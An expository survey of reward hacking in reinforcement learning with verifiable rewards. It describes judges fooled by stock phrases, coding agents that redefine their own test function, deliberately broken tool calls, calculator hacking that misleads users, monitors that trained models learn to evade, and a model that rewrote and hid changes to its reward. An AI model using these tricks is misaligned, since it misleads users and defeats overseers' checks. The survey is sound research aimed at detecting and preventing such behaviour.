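Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined what happens when a model trains on imperfect tests without anyone searching for loopholes. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. The reward came from the original tests in one arm and from only the additional tests in the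 other.

The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On problems outside the training set, scored by the additional tests, it did 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 points, so the weak tests had inflated its reward without measurably harming its performance.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests. About 48 percent (uncertainty range 36 to 61 percent) were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Rewards for wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Even for the largest persistent source of errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so training was rewarding a variety of bugs and no single trick became dominant.

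Sixteen sample programs per problem, written before training, were enough to find the weak tests. On the problems this check flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other problems. Results were broadly similar for two other model families, but all three models were small. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find something more systematic to exploit.

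### Sound answers and unsound reasoning

In one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of inferring the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. Training with a checker that also tested equivalent versions of each problem kept the gap between reward and correctness near zero.

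Computer-checked proofs prevent this kind of shortcut within the proof, but someone still has to translate the problem into formal language. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements that inflated scores and unprovable ones that lowered them.

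For most mathematics questions, a verifier checks only the final answer. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 percent of the answers accepted by rule-based checkers are correct, although one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. A student can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, and an answer-only verifier will accept the solution, even though the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Because training reinforces the whole text of an accepted solution, it makes the bad method more likely as well as the correct answer.

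Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, count right answers reached by invalid reasoning among the false positives that RLVR rewards. Such answers are false positives if the designers wanted a proof or a dependable method, but not if they needed only the number.

Grading every step is an obvious remedy, but it usually requires a trained model, which has weaknesses too. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 43 percent of the reward gained by training against such a grader disappeared when the solutions were reworded. In another, using such a grader as the only source of reward lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71 to 31 percent.

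### Judges that accept empty phrases

When a fixed rule cannot recognise every valid way to write an answer, developers often ask a language model to compare the answer with a reference. Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that these judges may accept a response that contains no answer, such as a single colon or a stock opening like "Thought Process:". According to Gupta and Joshi, such responses passed an average of 80.6 percent of the time with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8 percent with Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 percent with GPT-4o and 6.0 percent with OpenAI's o1. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting these responses.

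A model in training can find such phrases by itself. When Zhao and colleagues trained one against a judge they could fool, 94 percent of the model's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment in which five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that stopped changing within about 170 steps.

Retraining the judge on known trick phrases prevented the collapses in that experiment, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31 percent of the time. The judges had the reference answer, but that helps only if they compare the response with it.

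### Random and systematic errors

Other experiments suggest that verifier errors matter much less than this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. Each time a prompt came up, they reversed every test result for all the answers to it with a set probability. With up to 20 percent of these groups of answers reversed, the model finished within 1 point of one trained on clean results. The loss was about 2 points at 30 percent and became substantial only at 40 percent and above. The small losses were smaller than the uncertainty, which at 20 percent ranged from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

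The arithmetic explains why the model kept learning. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is

(1 − ε)A + ε(−A) = (1 − 2ε)A

At 20 percent noise, the average training update still points in the right direction but is only 60 percent as strong as it would be without noise. At 50 percent noise, it disappears.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the outcome of training with a more general measure, J, which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Random errors mostly just slow learning when J is positive, but when J is zero or negative, training fails even with more computing power. At equal J, a high rate of wrongly accepted answers often did more damage than a high rate of wrongly rejected ones.

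J works for random errors because a model cannot raise their rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, purely by chance. J is 0.6, and a right answer always gets more reward on average than a wrong one. Now suppose another verifier accepts every right answer and only the 2 percent of wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. Its J is 0.98, which looks much better. Yet a model that adds the phrase to every answer gets full reward even if all its answers are wrong. J is then zero, because the verifier accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

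Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors of this second kind systematic, because they depend on the question and the answer. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, training without this flaw reached 85.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6 percent when it was "python".

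Each word's effect depended on the kind of answer it came with. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but once every answer is accepted, the reward no longer pushes it to improve. Answers with the word "python" tended to include code, which the model could not run, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measured the link between a trigger and answer quality by averaging the true advantage of answers that contained the trigger. Common triggers that went with bad answers led to collapse, while those that went with good answers led to a plateau. Rare triggers that went with bad answers usually died out. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges, where hacking started earlier for habits that were more common in good answers.

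The number of errors a verifier made at the start of training poorly predicted the results. When one verifier accepted answers within a set distance above or below the right one, training stalled. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results were worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Rejecting correct answers did less harm in these experiments, even when the verifier did it systematically. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and the model usually still kept using the trigger word.

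The two sets of findings are compatible, because Plesner and colleagues state that their artificial noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also tried using language models, whose errors are less random, as verifiers. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier. Each result came from a single run, and the verifiers differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made.

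Models also tolerate only a limited amount of random noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards reversed, while a Qwen model tolerated 40 percent. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so findings that models tolerate noise may not hold for other model families.

### Mistakes that many questions share

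Zhang's weak tests fit this distinction poorly. Their errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed every time, yet the errors did not spread. Li and colleagues suggest that whether such errors spread depends on how many questions accept the same wrong answer.

They start from a case in which training should not change the mix of accepted answers. If training reaches the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. All accepted answers to a question have the same r, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If a tenth of them were wrong before training, a tenth are wrong afterwards. Actual training differs because one network answers every question, so an update for one question changes the answers to others.

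To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the verifier accepted the right product and one specific wrong number. That number could be different for every question or the same for several. Either way, the verifier would accept the same total number of errors.

Before training, an average of 12.8 percent of the network's accepted answers to each question were wrong. Training cut that share to 2.5 percent when each wrong number was accepted on only one question. When the same wrong number was accepted on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16.0 percent on average, and accuracy was 84.0 percent instead of 97.4. Individual runs varied a great deal, but the effect was clearer with GRPO, where the share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points when the questions shared a wrong number and fell by 10 when they didn't.

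Suppose a checker accepts the wrong answer 97 for 7 × 8 but rejects it for the other 63 questions. Training makes 97 more likely for 7 × 8 and less likely for the others. Because all the questions use the same weights, the rejections also make 97 less likely for 7 × 8. If the checker accepts 97 for every question, there are no rejections to counteract the increase. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing weights disappeared.

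Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every question, and the other removed errors specific to individual questions. Removing the shared error left the network 8 points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. The reward stayed above 97 percent in every case, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair was better.

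Bugs that slip past MBPP's tests are specific to particular problems, while "Thought Process:" can work on almost any question. This difference fits the different outcomes, but Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it on large language models. Their result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the highest rates, even errors that worked on only one question became more common.

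### Whether models recognise the errors

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what models learn about a flawed check as they train on it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known loopholes that let a program interfere with the tests. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models scored the replies.

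The model learned to judge a program's correctness at around step 27, to predict test results at around step 47 and to explain how to exploit the tests at around step 103. It did not begin hacking frequently until about step 164. When commenting on programs that passed the tests without solving the problem, it defended them as correct in 82 percent of cases at step 40 and 14 percent at step 200. Over the same period, the share of comments acknowledging that the program was wrong rose from 11 to 74 percent.

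These replies helped predict later hacking. Some saved versions of the model hacked less than 5 percent of the time but scored highly on all three questions. Twenty steps later, their average hacking rate was 37 percent. Switching to complete tests at about step 180 cut hacking from 40 to 3 percent, but the model could still explain the loopholes. When Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps.

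A program written to game its tests is easier to recognise as wrong than an honest attempt with an overlooked bug. Zhang asked two frontier models to assess their own MBPP programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Both models recognised the errors only weakly, and even the better one did much worse on these programs than on a weaker model's mistakes.

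## Tool calls that earn or save reward without helping the task

A tool call can change a model's reward even when it does nothing for the task. In a product that people were using, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI named this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking. A reward for consulting the web would encourage it, because typing a sum into the browser counts as a browser call. The arithmetic may well be right, but the user is misled into thinking the answer came from a search, which makes it look better supported than it is.

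Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to find such behaviour before a model's release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders count the known kinds. They found that the audit would have caught GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release.

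OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases studied. Its rate would therefore be above 322 per 100,000 replies, the rate at which GPT-5.4 stated as fact things it had marked as untrue in its own reasoning. Calculator hacking fell to 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted only 1.7 for GPT-5.4, its largest error for that model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product.

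A broader measure, the deception rate in production traffic, also fell, from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). That rate combines reward hacking with invented citations, false reports of tool results and other misstatements, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from a decline in the browser habit.

### Paying for the call

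Developers have a reason to reward tool calls, because a model often uses an unfamiliar tool badly at first and can learn to avoid it if training rewards only its answers. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw this in *DeepEyesV2* when they trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to write Python code for tasks such as cropping a picture. Its early code was often buggy or failed to run. As training continued, the model stopped writing code and answered directly after brief reasoning.

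The researchers then added a bonus for writing code. This worked at first, and the model produced code that ran. Later it settled into writing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments, which a computer ignores. A block of comments earned the bonus without risking a programming error.

Giving the bonus only when the answer is right doesn't close this loophole. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are right and earn 1, and four of them earn an extra 0.1 for including an empty code block. The average reward is 1.05, so the four answers with the block have an advantage of 0.05 and the other four have −0.05. The original GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation, which is also 0.05, so they become 1 and −1, the same as in a group where only half the answers are right. On questions that the model already answers reliably, a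 small bonus can therefore produce advantages as large as those that correctness produces on other questions.

The problem also appears in less extreme forms with other visual tools. *DeepEyesV2* took its bonus from an earlier model, DeepEyes. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that a bonus of this type quickly made a model rely on tools, but that raising tool use to 100 percent brought only marginal gains. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a crop-and-zoom tool. With the bonus, tool calls improved more answers but also spoiled more.

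In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding every tool call, useful or not, produced many redundant calls. A reward tied to the final answer made the model so cautious with its tools that it explored little.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, designed a tool-use bonus that is harder to collect with calls that don't help the task. Their agent operates desktop software and can either click on the screen or call a text tool that performs the same action directly. It called a tool in only 55 of 309 tasks. The bonus applied only to a call that ran without error, did more than read information, and did not repeat an earlier call with the same arguments.

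Fan and colleagues also had to make the bonus large enough to affect training. Each attempt could last 50 steps, and the training method spread the outcome reward across all of them, so a bonus included in that reward would have shrunk to about one ten-thousandth per step. They therefore added 0.1 directly to the advantage of each qualifying step, compared with about 0.07 from the outcome. A KL penalty tied to the starting model cancelled the effect, so they measured the divergence from the current policy instead.

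Within 23 training steps, the agent's use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3 to 33 percent. Of 48 tasks outside the training set, none went from failure to lasting success, and accuracy on the seven spreadsheet tasks among them that called for tools did not change.

The calls ran without error at least 98 percent of the time, but many accomplished nothing. None of 23 find-and-replace calls that used search patterns did what the task needed, and neither did any of 16 calls to convert a file format. The tool server reported success even when a search pattern matched no text. The bonus had safeguards against repeated and read-only calls, but find-and-replace calls that changed no text still earned it.

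Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked knowledge of how to use the tools, and that better training data would help more than a better reward. This has some support, since two other ways of increasing tool use, copying the agent's better attempts and adding tool instructions to its prompt, also left accuracy unchanged. But they ran each training setup only once, and a bonus that checked whether the document had changed would at least not have rewarded failed replacements.

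Hong and colleagues fixed their problem by teaching the model to use tools before starting reinforcement learning. They collected worked examples from stronger models, kept only those with correct answers and error-free code, and trained their model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for accuracy and format but no bonus for using tools. After the imitation stage, the model used tools on most questions. Reinforcement learning made it use them less often, though the number of calls still varied from question to question. On a test of 300 questions that combine looking, searching and reasoning, the trained model scored 28.3 percent. The untrained model scored 22.3 percent with the same search tools, and people scored 70 percent.

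### Searching because of a label

A model can learn to make needless tool calls even when it is rewarded only for correct answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. The model could use both web search, which helps with the factual questions, and Python, which helps with the mathematics.

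They then added a meaningless cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. One cue was a label reading "Source: WEB_INDEX_742", another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They used each cue in a separate training run. The cues had no bearing on whether a search was necessary, but during training they appeared only on questions where searching helped.

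Yang and colleagues tested the effect by giving the trained models mathematics problems with and without the cue. The problems came from DeepMath and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that the models had not trained on. The table shows how often the models searched the web.

| Cue used in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
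| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Source label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Adding the source label to a GSM8K problem raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but barely changed accuracy, which was 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without it. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same reward with or without the search, so it cannot discourage needless searches. With the answer tags, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4 to 81.6 percent, so needless calls may sometimes lower accuracy.

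The reverse experiment showed little effect. Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the mathematics problems and looked at the rate of needless Python calls on factual questions. The notebook header changed the rate on Natural Questions by −0.3 points, and the word "CODE" changed it by 0.7 points. A line that marks a file as a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line also raised it by 4.1 points in a model that had never seen the cue in training.

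Their explanation is that the model links a cue to a tool only if it is learning to use that tool well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while accuracy on the mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 percent. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Putting the programming cues on the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points, and putting the search cues on the mathematics problems produced no clear habit of using Python.

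Yang and colleagues infer that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. Their results fit that idea, but they compared only two tools, search and Python, and the model learned to use only one of them. They also ran each condition just once, for 30 training steps. The tools differ in other ways that could explain the difference in results.

The shortcut also depended on how consistently training paired the cue with the tool. Yang and colleagues used the answer tags as the cue and varied the share of cued training examples that were factual questions. At 100 percent, the cue added 21.7 points to the search rate on DeepMath. At 90 and 80 percent, it added 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70 percent the effect was zero, and at 60 and 50 percent it was about as small as in a model trained without the cue. The effect on GSM8K also dropped between 80 and 70 percent.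 The exact position of the drop is uncertain because each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that developers can prevent some shortcuts by using the same formatting for tasks that need different tools.

Yang and colleagues also tried a reward that judged each call. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and the call and decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each call that it judged unnecessary cost 0.5:

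total reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × the number of unnecessary calls

This reduced the effect of all three cues to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on the mathematics tests either improved or stayed close to that of a model trained without cues. Necessary calls earned nothing extra, so the model couldn't gain by making more of them.

The penalty is so large that the judge's mistakes can lead training to discourage useful searches. A right answer with two calls judged unnecessary gets a total reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. If the judge wrongly rejects a single useful search, searching raises the expected reward only when it increases the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points. A search that raised that chance from 40 to 80 percent would lower the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.3.

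### Broken calls and postponed edits

Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, learned to use tool calls to avoid losing reward. Cursor trains it partly on the responses of people using it for their own work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

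Cursor's Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid, so an attempt that ended in an invalid call never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail.

A simple scoring rule shows the incentive. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for a real attempt is

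p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is below 0 whenever p is less than one half, so on those tasks a broken call scores better than trying.

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In this illustration they then score −1, so a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. The threshold of one half comes from the chosen numbers. If success scores s and failure scores −f, then without the fix, breaking the call has the higher expected reward when p is below f/(s + f), so a harsher penalty for failure makes the loophole attractive on more tasks.

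Training can strengthen a behaviour even if it discards every example of it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the reward sets the direction and size of each update, so a discarded attempt, like one with a reward of 0, produces no update of its own. But at a 20 percent success rate, four real attempts fail for every one that succeeds, and training makes those failures less probable. Some of the probability they lose goes to broken calls. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as breaking its calls deliberately, but this process would work even in a model that did not understand the scoring, as long as it responded differently to tasks that look hard.

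Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed. The share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply, but Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

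Broken calls are never useful, so Cursor could penalise them all, but clarifying questions are often the right response to an ambiguous request, and Cursor wants Composer to ask them. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula, but the same scoring rule can illustrate the effect of a modest change. If a question scores −0.4 instead of 0, asking beats editing only when 2p − 1 is below −0.4, meaning the edit has less than a 30 percent chance of success. The model can still ask when it would otherwise be guessing, but it no longer gains by asking about an edit that has a 40 percent chance of success.

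OpenAI tracks a similar habit that it calls "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of finishing the task. Williams and colleagues counted 45.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 17.6 in GPT-5.4. These figures don't show that the cause was the same as in Composer.

### Whether real users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users, they say, will object because they want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report.

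There is good evidence that real conversations reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. Williams and colleagues compared how well their simulated deployments and OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts predicted changes in disallowed content between releases. In the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Models can also recognise artificial tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test therefore has less opportunity to do so with real users.

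Cursor's claim goes further, because it relies on users' reactions to correct the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but such a reward would have no loophole. In both of their examples, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. A user who ran into a broken call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded that example, so the annoyance could not affect training. Cursor discovered the postponed edits through its monitoring, while the reward was still encouraging them.

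Users may also fail to object. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, did well in its trial with real users. Calculator hacking is hard for users to notice because the reply looks like the result of a search. OpenAI's graders had an advantage over users because they could read the model's private reasoning.

A sensible measure of user satisfaction can improve even as the model completes fewer requests. Cursor reported that Composer 1.5 improved in a live comparison, with edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code and 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains may be real, but postponing edits could raise the first figure without making the model better at coding. Suppose that a model receives 60 easy requests, on which 90 percent of its edits last, and 40 hard ones, on which 40 percent do. If it edits every time, 70 of its 100 edits last. If it asks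 a question instead of editing on every hard request, 54 of its 60 edits last. The survival rate rises from 70 to 90 percent, while the number of requests completed at the first reply falls from 70 to 54. The change would show up in the share of replies that contain an edit, which Jackson and colleagues also chart, because that share would drop from 100 to 60 percent.

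## Coding agents that can change their own tests

Coding agents can sometimes change the program that scores them. An agent's reward comes from running its code against tests, and if the agent or its code can access those tests, incorrect code can pass. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, avoided bad scores by making broken tool calls and did not change its scoring program.

### How a grader becomes writable

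A grader has to run a program to find out whether it works, and the simplest way is to load the program and the tests into the same process. In Python, a function's name refers to whichever definition the computer loaded last. Suppose the environment loads a function that runs the tests, then loads a solution that defines a function with the same name. The solution's version replaces the original, and the environment calls a test function that the model wrote.

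Agents that repair larger projects can often reach the tests through the file system. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build these tasks. They take a bug and its fix from a public repository, give the agent the code from before the fix, and reward it if its final version passes tests that the old code failed. The agent needs permission to edit files, which can include the test files unless the developers restrict it. Known hacks include changing or deleting tests and ending the program early with a success signal.

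*Maco-RL* (2026), a system for training agents on many kinds of task, isolates the protected test files and restores them so that an agent's edits can't affect the final score. Restoring files doesn't stop a program from ending the test run early. To prevent that, the grader has to run outside the program's process and check that the tests finished.

Tampering can last longer in agents that improve their own software, where one act can affect every later round of improvement. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that these agents keep changes to their harness, the code that surrounds the model, and build on them.

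### A solution that replaces its tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda studied the shared-process flaw in an open experiment they first released in December 2025. They used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing the tests. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that it could define this function itself.

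Qwen had no tools to call, but the environment ran whatever code it wrote, so it could change the grader. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the grading function but failed the real tests. They separately counted answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem.

Before training, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one every four steps. In the December version, hacking became dominant after roughly 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79 percent of the model's answers to test problems were hacks, and another 14 percent replaced the test function even though the solution was correct. Some replacement functions did nothing. Others printed results without checking them or tested only the easy examples in the problem statement. In some runs, correct answers became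 rarer towards the end as plain hacks replaced them.

A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so the behaviour came from the reward and not just from a misreading of the prompt. The wording may still have mattered, because the hack rate was only about 21 percent when the prompt explained that the function would raise an error if a test failed. The researchers tried this wording only once.

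GRPO reinforces a trick most strongly on problems that the model rarely solves, so hard problems should encourage hacking. Wong and colleagues found that they did. The model hacked in all ten runs on the standard problems, which it solved 20 percent of the time before training. On an easier set, which it solved 49 percent of the time before training, it hacked in six of ten runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Training for twice as long on the easier set made little difference.

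Other coding environments have not produced hacking so readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit the grader very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. One possible reason for the difference is that the LeetCode prompts named the function the model had to replace, which made the loophole easier to find by chance.

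### Penalties, screening and prompts

The December version compared several ways to stop the hack, with three training runs for each. Most used a monitor to flag suspected hacks. The environment then either subtracted 3.0 from a flagged answer's reward or screened the answer out of the update. The monitors were a perfect monitor that used the results of the real tests, a probe that used a small classifier to read the model's internal activity, and a judge that was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

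Inoculation prompting needed no monitor. During training, the researchers added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests or exploit loopholes. They removed it afterwards, hoping the model would then stop hacking.

| Method | Hacking after training | Effect on coding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% of answers | Better than training without the loophole |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% of answers | Better than training without the loophole |
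| Probe, penalty | 0% of answers | Less harm than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One of three runs hacked | Less harm than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | Mostly prevented | Clear loss |
| Judge, screening | Two of three runs hacked | Clear loss |
| Inoculation prompts | From rare to almost constant | Largest loss with the most protective prompt |

The perfect monitor shows what is possible, but a developer who had one would use it as the grader. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper on the same coding environment, nonetheless reported that the best methods matched training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

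The larger experiment of November 2026, with ten runs of 400 steps for each setting, was less encouraging. When Wong and colleagues based the penalty on a probe or a judge, the models still hacked in most runs because they learned to write hacks that the monitors missed. The successful probe in the December version was trained on examples of this loophole, whereas the new one was trained on other kinds of data. A probe trained on hacks from three of the unmonitored runs suppressed the behaviour again, but developers can build such a probe only after they have seen the hack.

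Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 performed similarly as judges on a fixed set of examples before training, but the choice between them affected accuracy on the real tests. The untrained model solved about 12 percent of the test problems. Runs judged by Qwen3 235B ended at 12.7 percent, so they had learned almost nothing useful, while runs judged by GLM 5.1 ended at 19.4 percent. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

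Even a monitor whose mistakes are random has to be very accurate when the problems are hard. Let a be its accuracy and s the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. If a hack always passes and each flagged answer loses 3, the expected rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

The honest attempt earns more than the hack only if the monitor's accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − s/2, where s is the model's success rate. With 90 percent accuracy and a 35 percent success rate, the honest attempt earns 1.25 and the hack earns 0.80, the figures Wong and colleagues give. If the model can solve a problem only 10 percent of the time, the monitor must be more than 95 percent accurate. If the model can never solve it, no imperfect monitor is accurate enough at this penalty. At 90 percent accuracy, a penalty above 3.75 makes hacking the worse option even on impossible problems.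 But a larger penalty also takes more reward from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

Limiting how training changes the model's reading of the task can reduce reward hacking without a monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a KL penalty on the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, but not on its answers. Across three tasks, the penalty kept hack rates under 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under standard training.

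*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes another experiment in which a model learned to rewrite its test function, this time replacing the checks with print statements. The researchers gave the model write access on purpose, to study how hacking develops, and they acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening inside the model.

### Reward tampering without a reward for it

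*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model would rewrite its own reward if training had never reinforced that act. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that each gave it an opportunity to cheat. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views. Later tasks allowed more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, but did not train it in that setting.

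The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model out of the flattery it learned in the first task reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, and standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

Anthropic itself raised the main objections to the study's realism. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. They made no claim about how often models in everyday use would tamper with their rewards.

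The low rate is not very reassuring, because Anthropic measured tampering without reinforcing it. In the LeetCode experiment, Qwen started with a similarly low rate of hacking, about one answer in 1,100, and reached 79 percent once the hack earned reward. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. Much of the objection about realism doesn't apply to the LeetCode experiment, because nobody had taught or told Qwen to cheat beforehand.

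### Choice or habit

After training, Qwen often replaced the test function even when its solution was already correct. This gained it nothing, so the behaviour looked like a habit. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a different pattern in the most capable models. Older systems found hacks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how their work is evaluated and then deliberately act to get a high reward.

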